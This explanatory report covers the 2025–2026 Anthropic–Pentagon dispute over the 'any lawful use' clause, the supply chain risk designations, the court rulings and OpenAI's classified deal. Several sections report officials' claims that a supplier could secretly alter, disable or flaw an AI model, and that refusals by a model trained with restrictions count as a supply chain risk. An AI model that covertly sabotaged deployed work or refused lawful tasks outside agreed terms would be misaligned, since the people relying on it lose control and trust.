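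GSA later said that agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to a lengthy purchase. FedScoop's sources said the low prices also seemed designed to speed up adoption and push officials to approve AI tools faster. When a product costs nothing, the people who check its security and suitability become the main obstacle to using it, and they may come under pressure to hurry.

The companies presumably accepted the losses to win long-term customers. Under the flat fee, an agency paid $1 no matter how much its staff used ChatGPT. Under the half-price offer that OpenAI and GSA agreed on for October 2026 onward, the bill rises with use. An agency can stop ordering, but by then its employees may have spent a year building their work around the product. GSA credits its AI agreements with about $1.4 billion in savings and with expanding access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees.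 If it calculated the savings from list prices, the figure includes money that many agencies would never have spent.

The low price also came with little assurance of continued access. GSA terminated Anthropic's OneGov agreement on February 27, 2026, the day President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's technology. An agency that signed up at launch was about six and a half months into its year of Claude.

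## Anthropic and the "any lawful use" clause

When Anthropic and the Pentagon began negotiating over GenAI.mil in the fall of 2025, the military was already using Claude under the usage policy that its platform partners had accepted. The Pentagon wanted different terms for the new deployment. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the military, its contractors and subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic says the Pentagon first made this demand in September.

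Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

### The January 9 memorandum

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a general policy in his January 9 AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary in charge of acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

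In the six-page memorandum, Hegseth also told the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, to get companies' latest models to military users within 30 days of public release, and he made this a "primary procurement criterion" for future purchases. Anthropic would probably have struggled to meet that deadline with Claude Gov, because the Pentagon tested each new version.

CDAO also had 90 days to write benchmarks for "model objectivity", another primary criterion. Hegseth banned models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers, but did not explain how to distinguish such tuning from the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. The "any lawful use" clause doesn't settle this either, because it governs what the customer may do with the model. A company could sign it and still deliver a model that refuses some lawful requests.

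Other terms make suppliers easier to replace. Program managers must require modular systems, documented well enough for another firm to connect its product without the prime contractor's help. CDAO must measure how much people use each AI system and how much it helps them, and the Pentagon will rely mainly on those figures to decide which systems to fund or retire.

Hegseth thought that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that a model does not reliably do what people intend. He created a monthly Barrier Removal Board with the power to waive any requirement that does not come from a statute, and he counted testing and evaluation rules among the possible barriers. One of his seven priority projects was to develop AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (The kill chain is the sequence of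 steps from finding a target to attacking it.)

GenAI.mil was another priority project. It was then an office tool for unclassified work, with no role in running autonomous weapons, but Hegseth wanted it to give three million people access to AI models "at all classification levels". Anthropic's two limits therefore mattered even for this platform, because terms the company accepted for office work could later have applied to much more sensitive uses.

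### Three months of emails

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 4, 2025, to March 4, 2026. Many of the emails became public in June through one of Anthropic's lawsuits.

In January, after weeks of silence, Michael wrote that he was "hoping that we are closer to engaging with your revised POV", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). Amodei repeated his two limits. Michael replied that they were "just not workable" and offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles". By February 15, Amodei had written in an email, published in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026), that some of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language".

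The two sides also argued in public. In January, Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

Michael had a possible conflict of interest because, according to The Next Web, his financial disclosures showed stock in xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors. This doesn't explain the demand, because Hegseth had ordered the same clause for every supplier.

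### Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons

Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because of their unreliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to choose and attack targets with no human involved. A mistake could kill American troops or civilians. He supported partly autonomous weapons, such as those in use in Ukraine, and thought that fully autonomous ones might eventually be critical to national defense. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the technology more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

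Language models make mistakes unpredictably, and the court noted that the risks grow when a model acts with little or no supervision. It is less clear that the developer should decide when a model is good enough to use. The Pentagon knows far more than Anthropic about weapons, runs its own tests, and can keep a model out of weapons if it finds the model unreliable.

Amodei answered in a January 15 email that the limits reflected what Anthropic knew about its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". That knowledge could help with rare faults that the Pentagon's tests may miss. The joint research he proposed would have drawn on both sides' expertise.

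The Pentagon's best counterargument is that many people could die in a hypersonic missile attack if the military had to wait for a person to approve each interception. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported that Michael was outraged in early December by Amodei's answer to a hypothetical question about such missiles heading for the United States.

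Michael told Amodei there was "no distinction in our world" between defensive and offensive weapons, which suggests that Amodei had tried to separate them. Michael had a point, since similar targeting software can serve both. But his reply meant that the Pentagon would not settle for an exception covering missile defense.

### Anthropic's argument about surveillance

Anthropic argued that surveillance law was out of date. Amodei pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but an AI model can combine them into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life", and do so for the whole population. If combining records this way is legal, a promise to use Claude only for lawful purposes does not rule it out.

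Anthropic also warned the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. An analyst who asked about one suspect could end up with files on everyone the suspect had met.

A defender of the Pentagon could accept all of this and still argue that Congress should fix the law. Voters can remove a legislator who gets surveillance policy wrong, but they can't remove Amodei. But Amodei wrote that members of both parties had already objected to the government's purchases of personal data, and the purchases were still legal when Anthropic had to decide what to sell.

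### The Pentagon's argument about who decides

Michael argued that the government, rather than individual technology firms, should have the final say on how the military uses AI, a person familiar with the talks told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Hegseth wrote that the future of the armed forces was a matter for the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives".

Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. In his view, Anthropic was not making military decisions by declining to sell its product for two purposes, because the Pentagon could choose another supplier. The government also routinely accepts sellers' licenses when it buys commercial software, but few software licenses rule out a whole category of military operation.

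Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Anthropic answered that it could not veto anything because it has no access to a deployed model. Amodei also said he knew of no operation that the limits had obstructed.

This is a good answer to the fear that Anthropic might disable Claude during a battle, but it does not settle the Pentagon's objection. An officer who intends to honor a contract has to respect its prohibitions even if nobody can enforce them. Some cases would be unclear, such as a drone that a person launches but that picks its own target within an area. If each supplier had its own prohibitions, a commander using several models would have to keep track of them all.

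Joel Thayer, who had supported the government in court, made a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He wrote that there was "operational uncertainty" when a company the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business.

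Neither side seriously disputed that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers, and Anthropic accepted that the two should part if they could not agree. They disagreed over whether a company could remain a supplier while keeping its own limits on use.

Michael later made a broader objection. According to Semafor, he said on a podcast that he did not want Lockheed Martin to design weapons with Claude because he could not trust the output of a company "so wedded to their own policy preferences". An "any lawful use" clause would not have solved this problem, because signing it would not have changed the model. If Michael already held this view during the talks, it is hard to see why he spent months trying to get Anthropic to sign.

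### The disputed meeting of December 4

In a memo of March 2, 2026, Michael charged that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The Pentagon used the memo to justify designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. In a court declaration three weeks later, Michael traced the charge to a negotiating meeting on December 4, 2025. According to him, Anthropic's leaders had said that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get authorization for an exception to one of Anthropic's two limits.

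Anthropic denies ever asking for an approval role. The district court found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

The two accounts may describe the same offer. The court understood Michael to mean Anthropic's willingness to allow exceptions. Anthropic could have seen this as a concession, because it would turn an absolute ban into one the company might lift in an emergency. Michael could have taken it to mean that a general would need to phone a supplier while missiles were in the air. Albergotti also places the argument about hypersonic missiles in early December, so it may have come up at the same meeting.

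If Anthropic did propose telephone calls, the Pentagon was right to reject the idea. An executive might be unreachable during an attack and would know much less about the situation than the officer calling. The two sides could have covered emergencies in the contract instead.

Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, while talking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The court record does not show whether the executive was worried about the law, the ethics or Claude's ability to do the job. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

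### Two opposite threats

Amodei met Hegseth on February 24. The only detailed account comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, and the government did not dispute it in court. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it.

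Hegseth ended the meeting by giving Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree to all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply chain risk, which can exclude a company from sensitive systems, and would bar it from working with the military's partners or any other agency. He warned that the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

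Amodei called these threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. The threats conflict as judgments about Claude, but they were compatible as bargaining threats, since carrying out either would end the military's dependence on a model whose terms it rejected. Hegseth did not claim at the meeting that Claude was unsafe or compromised, which suggests that he was more interested in the contract than in a security problem.

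Anthropic's competitors were more accommodating, as Hegseth said. Fortune (2026) reported on February 27 that OpenAI and xAI had agreed to contracts covering all lawful purposes. OpenAI's classified-network agreement, however, would have its own wording. More than 330 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter supporting Anthropic and urging their leaders to follow its example.

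Amodei answered on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede". O'Brien (2026) reported that the company objected to the Pentagon's latest contract language but was not walking away from the talks. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier and to keep Claude available on Anthropic's proposed terms for as long as the military needed it.

The Pentagon had sent drafts that seemed to accept the two limits. Amodei said in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post that they contained phrases such as "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate". Such wording would let the Pentagon set the limits aside whenever it saw fit. Amodei told Michael that the language seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

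President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply chain risk.

### "Very close"

But the negotiations continued. On March 2, Michael finished the memo that described Anthropic as a "hostile party", and Hegseth formally made the designation on March 3. The next morning, Michael sent Amodei updated contract language and thanked him for returning the last draft so quickly. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, adding that he was "running out of time".

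Hegseth's letter reached Anthropic later that day. In his March 5 statement, *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said the company saw no choice but to go to court. The judge in California later found it hard to reconcile Michael's email with his claim, two days earlier, that Anthropic was an unacceptable threat.

Many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei thought the two sides had been "within inches of a deal", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But even a small difference in wording could have mattered a great deal. Late in the talks, the Pentagon asked to remove a clause on "bulk acquisition and analysis of data", according to an internal memo from Amodei to his staff, reported by the news aggregator Coinlive. Such a clause could have covered the purchased records central to Anthropic's argument about surveillance. Without it, the Pentagon might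 have accepted a ban on mass surveillance and still used Claude to analyze millions of Americans' location data.

Amodei's memo reportedly dates from February 27, so Michael's optimism on March 4 may reflect a later compromise. Any such compromise did not last. Fortune (2026) reported that in early March Amodei spoke of "productive conversations" over the previous few days, but Michael then announced on X that there was no active negotiation. Three weeks later, Axios reported that Hegseth still insisted on "all lawful uses".

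### Changing the terms of a model already in use

The Pentagon asked for new terms after it had built Claude into its work. According to an appeals court order that appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), it had begun using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024. Hegseth had other suppliers, but Claude was reportedly still the only frontier model on classified systems, so none of them could immediately take over its work there.

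The restrictions were in agreements between Anthropic and its platform partners, so the Pentagon could not rewrite them on its own. It did have ordinary ways to escape them, which Anthropic listed in its appeal brief, such as ending a contract for the government's convenience or negotiating with a prime contractor to remove a subcontractor. Either step would have freed the Pentagon from Anthropic's terms, but it would also have lost Claude. Hegseth hoped to get Claude on new terms without Anthropic's consent by threatening to use the Defense Production Act.

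He ordered Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months while the military found replacements. Axios reported in late March that the military was using Claude extensively in the war with Iran. The limits in the old usage policy, which the Pentagon had called unworkable, presumably still applied.

Anthropic also had less freedom than an ordinary supplier that turns down a new contract. It could not withdraw a model already on a classified network, and Trump threatened it with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the transition. The talks had begun over one additional platform, but Anthropic also lost its existing Pentagon business, including its 2025 agreement with CDAO.

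The courts have disagreed about whether the government may punish a company in this way. The California judge ruled for Anthropic in August 2026. In September, the D.C. Circuit upheld a separate Pentagon designation, made after Anthropic "refused to relax contractual prohibitions" (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

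Hegseth's memorandum would spare the Pentagon most of these difficulties with future suppliers. Suppliers would have to accept the "any lawful use" clause before the military came to rely on their models, and modular systems would make it easier to replace a supplier that later changed its mind. But the Pentagon also wants every new model within 30 days of release, so it will still need its suppliers' cooperation several times a year.

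## The supply chain risk designation and the court rulings

Between February 27 and March 5, 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the government ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, told military contractors to cut off the company, and designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon could have ended the dispute by buying from another company instead. One federal court struck down most of the measures in August, and another upheld one of the designations in September.

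### A week of orders

President Trump's February 27 post about Anthropic applied to "EVERY Federal Agency", including those with no military role. Agencies already using Claude, such as the Pentagon, had six months to phase it out. Trump added that the government "will not do business with them again".

A little over an hour later, Defense Secretary Hegseth posted a ban that reached beyond the government, barring every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this meant that a firm that sold boots to the Army could no longer use Claude to answer customer emails. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed such a ban and asked the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California to assume that Hegseth could not have meant it. But he never withdrew it, and at a hearing in March the government had refused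 to accept a court order against it.

Civilian agencies acted before the formal paperwork was done. On the day of Trump's post, the General Services Administration announced it was suspending Claude on USAi, its AI service for agencies, and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP and strip them out as a sub [subcontractor]". The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorize a Claude model. The National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders.

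Hegseth signed the two designations on March 3, and Anthropic received notice the following day. On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer told military organizations to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days, or by about September 1. The organizations also had to add the prohibition to current and future contracts with defense companies.

### Two laws, two definitions

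Congress passed the first law, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, in 2010 because it worried that a global technology industry left the Pentagon open to attacks through its suppliers. In its 2012 instructions, the Pentagon described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

The second law, section 4713 of title 41, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and defines supply chain risk more broadly.

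| | 2010 law | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| How | Sabotage, malicious unwanted functions, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious unwanted functions, extracting data, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What the law protects | The Pentagon's national security systems | Certain information technology products and the data on them |
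| Findings required | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Other steps | Consult procurement officials and explain the decision to Congress | Give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, which an agency may delay if the need is urgent |
| Reach | Products for national security systems, whether the supplier is a contractor or a subcontractor | The agency's contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts for the agency's work |
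| Where a supplier can sue | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Neither law lets the Pentagon tell a contractor what to use in unrelated business. The 2010 law even exempts equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to its military work. It also does not authorize the defense secretary to exclude a company from other agencies, so Trump's government-wide order needed another legal basis.

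### The Pentagon's four-page case

The Pentagon based both designations largely on a four-page memo that Emil Michael, its chief negotiator with Anthropic, finished on March 2. He wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He also wrote that Claude could "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

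Michael had to explain why he now considered Anthropic a threat after it had supplied the military for about two years. He said that the company had insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for a role in approving operations (which Anthropic denies), and exploited the talks for publicity. He also said that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

The claim that Anthropic might interfere during an operation did not hold up in the lawsuit, because Anthropic cannot access a model once it is deployed. On March 17, Michael said in a declaration that Anthropic was "reasonably likely" to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, he filed another declaration that discussed only the risk from new versions.

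New versions of Claude are a more serious concern, since the Pentagon's tests could miss a hidden flaw. But the Pentagon decides when to install a new version, and any other AI company could hide a flaw too. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models. They did not claim that the Pentagon's audit of its existing Anthropic software had found any tampering. The government's remaining argument was that Anthropic in particular could not be trusted.

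The Pentagon's files contain little support for this distrust. Before March 2, it had not identified any supply chain risk from Anthropic. The only earlier document it produced to support the designation was a vendor's background report on the company from February 26, two days after Hegseth threatened the designation. The judge found no evidence of the alleged risks in that report.

The most concrete item in the memo is the operation that an Anthropic executive had questioned. Press reports that Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit described the company expressing concern to Palantir about the use of Claude in the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether the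 company would make its software stop working.

The episode is very weak evidence that Anthropic would sabotage a model, although a commander might well be uneasy to learn that a supplier was asking questions about an operation. Michael's memo describes the use as "clearly permitted" by Anthropic's contract with the prime contractor, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to it. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop it. The episode is, however, a reason to expect future arguments over the contract.

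### Contractors, customers and revenue

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 that suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings and the designation under the 2010 law. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The judges saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and did not want to manage the Pentagon's AI purchases during a war, but they agreed to hear the case quickly.

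MeriTalk reported that, in practice, Anthropic was excluded from Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies, and defense contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the April decision a "resounding victory for military readiness".

Some of the damage had already spread beyond defense. More than 100 business customers had told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the California court that their members faced a "compliance crisis" because nobody had said what to do about products that already contained work done with Claude.

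Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between 50% and 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers. It put the total loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic was the plaintiff, and the injunction meant that nobody could check its forecast against events. The government pointed to news reports that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave them little weight because the injunction was by then in force. The reports do suggest that Anthropic could withstand the one designation that remained.

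### The phase-out and Mythos

The injunction did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. Lin said the Pentagon could move to other suppliers by lawful means, and the 2018 designation still excluded Anthropic. By September, the Pentagon had reportedly moved about 90% of the classified work to other companies' models, although accounts of the phase-out in October conflicted.

Meanwhile, other officials were seeking more of Anthropic's technology. On April 7, the company announced a project to use its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. It had briefed senior officials at several agencies beforehand and later gave government partners access. On April 17, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. According to news reports from around that time, which Anthropic filed in court, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to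 use the model, and NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun deploying it.

The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had just persuaded the D.C. Circuit to leave its exclusion of Anthropic in place. The government gave Lin no evidence to explain why it would work with a company it considered an intolerable risk. Helping to secure the government's software would give a company an excellent opportunity for sabotage, even though the government might have argued that experts have time to check a model's advice about software flaws and a soldier in combat does not.

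### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27 without a trial because the important facts were undisputed. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI suppliers and considered whether it could also impose these penalties.

Lin first found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the penalties would discourage an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the penalties. The government argued that contract talks involve no protected speech. Lin disagreed because Anthropic had been debating how the government should use AI, which is a matter of public concern.

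Lin drew her evidence of motive largely from the officials' statements. Hegseth had condemned Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael had complained that the company "opted to publicly spat" with the Pentagon and was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also thought that announcing the punishment on social media before doing the paperwork made little sense except as a way to make an example of Anthropic.

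The government answered that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract terms without saying so publicly. Some evidence supports this. Trump complained in his post that Anthropic was trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service". Hegseth had threatened the designation on February 24, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and tied it to whether Anthropic would sign.

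Lin replied that the dispute was already in the press when Hegseth made his threat. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which officials praised the company and gave it a security clearance. The government's lawyers had also told her that the Pentagon feared secret changes to Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If so, signing the contract would not have removed the supposed risk. The motives were probably mixed, but the government had to prove that it would have imposed the same penalties without the speech, and its own arguments made this hard.

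When the government acts as a customer, courts give it more freedom and weigh its needs against the contractor's right to speak. Lin held that this balancing test did not apply to measures as broad as a ban on private commerce, and that Anthropic would have won under it anyway. At the hearing, she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

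Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process. Except in an emergency, a company has a right to notice and a chance to respond before the government labels it a security threat and bars it from federal work. With notice, Anthropic could have corrected Michael's mistaken belief that it controlled deployed models. Lin did not consider the danger from future versions an emergency, because the Pentagon could decline to install them.

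On the 2010 law, she concluded that Anthropic did not fit the definition of a supply chain risk. Congress had aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". A supplier does not become an adversary by being stubborn. The Pentagon had also broken the required procedure:

- Hegseth wrote that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record shows that anyone considered them.
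- His letters to Congress left out the required discussion of those measures.
- The Pentagon's regulations call for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

The government called these errors harmless, but Lin would not assume that Hegseth would have made the same decision with better information. She also found that the stated reasons were a pretext, in part because Michael wrote the justification one business day after Hegseth announced the decision.

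Lin ruled against Anthropic on some claims. She rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, saying the company had not developed the argument enough. She also ruled for several agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, on the claim that they had unlawfully ended their dealings with Anthropic, because the record did not show that they had made a final decision.

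### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The case under the 2018 law went to three judges. Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, ruled for the Pentagon on September 25, and Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

Katsas's opinion depends heavily on the ordinary meanings of two verbs in the law. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. On this reading, a company that trains a model to refuse a task manipulates the model and thereby denies the customer that function. Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

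The majority then readily found a risk. Anthropic openly trains Claude to follow restrictions, such as refusing to help make biological or nuclear weapons, and broader principles, such as respect for privacy. The D.C. Circuit noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. It added that the dispute over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

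Anthropic's point that it has no remote "kill switch" did not help its case, because the company shapes each new version of Claude and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The same concern had come up at oral argument in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas as saying that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work".

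This is a better argument than Michael's, since it does not depend on Anthropic interfering with a deployed model or deceiving anyone. But other AI companies also train their models to refuse some requests, so an agency could find the same kind of risk in any of them. The main remaining safeguard is the requirement to consider less intrusive measures, which the majority applied leniently. It accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining each contractor's possible uses of Claude.

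Anthropic also objected that it had received no notice before the decision. The majority held that any error was harmless because the Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting documents on March 19 and considered the company's response, and Hegseth declined to change his decision on June 3. The majority also held that the need to move quickly satisfied the Constitution's due process requirement. That urgency is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's plan to keep using Claude for up to six months, although a military may reasonably want to start removing a product at once even if it can't finish until later.

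The majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety as free speech but found that this advocacy had not caused the exclusion. In its view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic would not accept "a contract term that the Department deemed essential". This finding fits poorly with the majority's reading of the law, because the risk it identified comes partly from Claude's training, which the contract term would not have changed.

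*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority's broader view that the president and the defense secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks". The think tank AFPI, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government, had made a similar argument about who should answer for decisions in war. Many others filed briefs for Anthropic, including former military officers, former judges and employees of OpenAI and Google.

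### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson disagreed about what "manipulate" means. Because the word ends a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she reasoned that it should cover the same kind of behavior, which she described as "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". The law's history also convinced her that Congress had "nefarious actors" in mind. A contractor that openly enforces the limits in its contract does not fit that description, even if the government dislikes those limits.

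Henderson's reading makes better sense of the law as a whole, because ordinary commercial restrictions seem out of place in a statute about compromised products. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained what threats it had in mind. A defender of the majority could reply that Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list and could have required malice throughout if it had wanted to.

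She also worried that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The Pentagon has always been able to choose another supplier, but under the majority's reading it can also stop other companies from using a supplier in their Pentagon work.

### How both rulings can stand

The courts were reviewing different decisions under different laws. Lin had to decide whether Anthropic was a potential "adversary", while the D.C. Circuit could uphold the Pentagon's decision if "any person" might manipulate a product. Katsas wrote that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition. Lin also could not have set aside the designation made under the 2018 law, because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority to review such designations.

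The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. Both courts considered the same dispute and much of the same evidence, but Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for speaking, while the D.C. Circuit majority concluded that they had excluded it for refusing a contract term. Lin was also judging Trump's and Hegseth's posts, which contain the most openly hostile language. That doesn't fully explain the difference, because she also found retaliation in the formal designation under the 2010 law, which Hegseth signed on the same day as the designation that survived.

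Under the two rulings, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. Other agencies can still buy Claude, and by October the General Services Administration was again offering it to them at a discount. Contractors can also use Claude in their other business, but some may decide that keeping that business separate from their Pentagon work is not worth the trouble. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

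### The appeals

The government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency order to suspend the injunction. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. After Lin's final decision, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal it too.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, preferably before all its judges instead of a panel of three. The company argued that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the court's decision conflicted with Lin's ruling and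 Supreme Court precedent.

The court had not announced a decision by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, noting that it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast, and even if the full court takes the case, the exclusion will remain in force during its review unless the judges suspend it.

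## OpenAI's classified-network agreement of February 2026

President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, 2026. By 10:12 p.m. in Washington, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026) had reported that OpenAI would put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly backed Anthropic's position hours earlier.

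Altman said OpenAI's agreement reflected the same principles on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons that Anthropic had sought. The Pentagon had spent months rejecting Anthropic's limits, so either it had changed its mind or OpenAI's limits were different. The published wording mostly suggests that the limits were different, although an amendment three days later brought OpenAI's limits on surveillance closer to Anthropic's.

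The classified deal expanded OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement. Earlier in February, OpenAI had accepted "all lawful uses" for ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform, according to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*. OpenAI offered the military the same ChatGPT as everyone else, with its usual refusals.

### The clauses OpenAI published

The next day, OpenAI published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The excerpt's first sentence lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols", which the excerpt does not name. The Pentagon sets its own operational requirements, so that condition hardly restrains it.

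Under the remaining clauses, the Pentagon may not:

- let the model "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control;
- let it take over other high-stakes decisions that the same authorities reserve for a person;
- deploy AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems without rigorous testing in realistic conditions, as its Directive 3000.09 of January 25, 2023, requires;
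- handle private information in intelligence work except in line with the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), Executive Order 12333 on intelligence, and directives requiring a defined foreign intelligence purpose;
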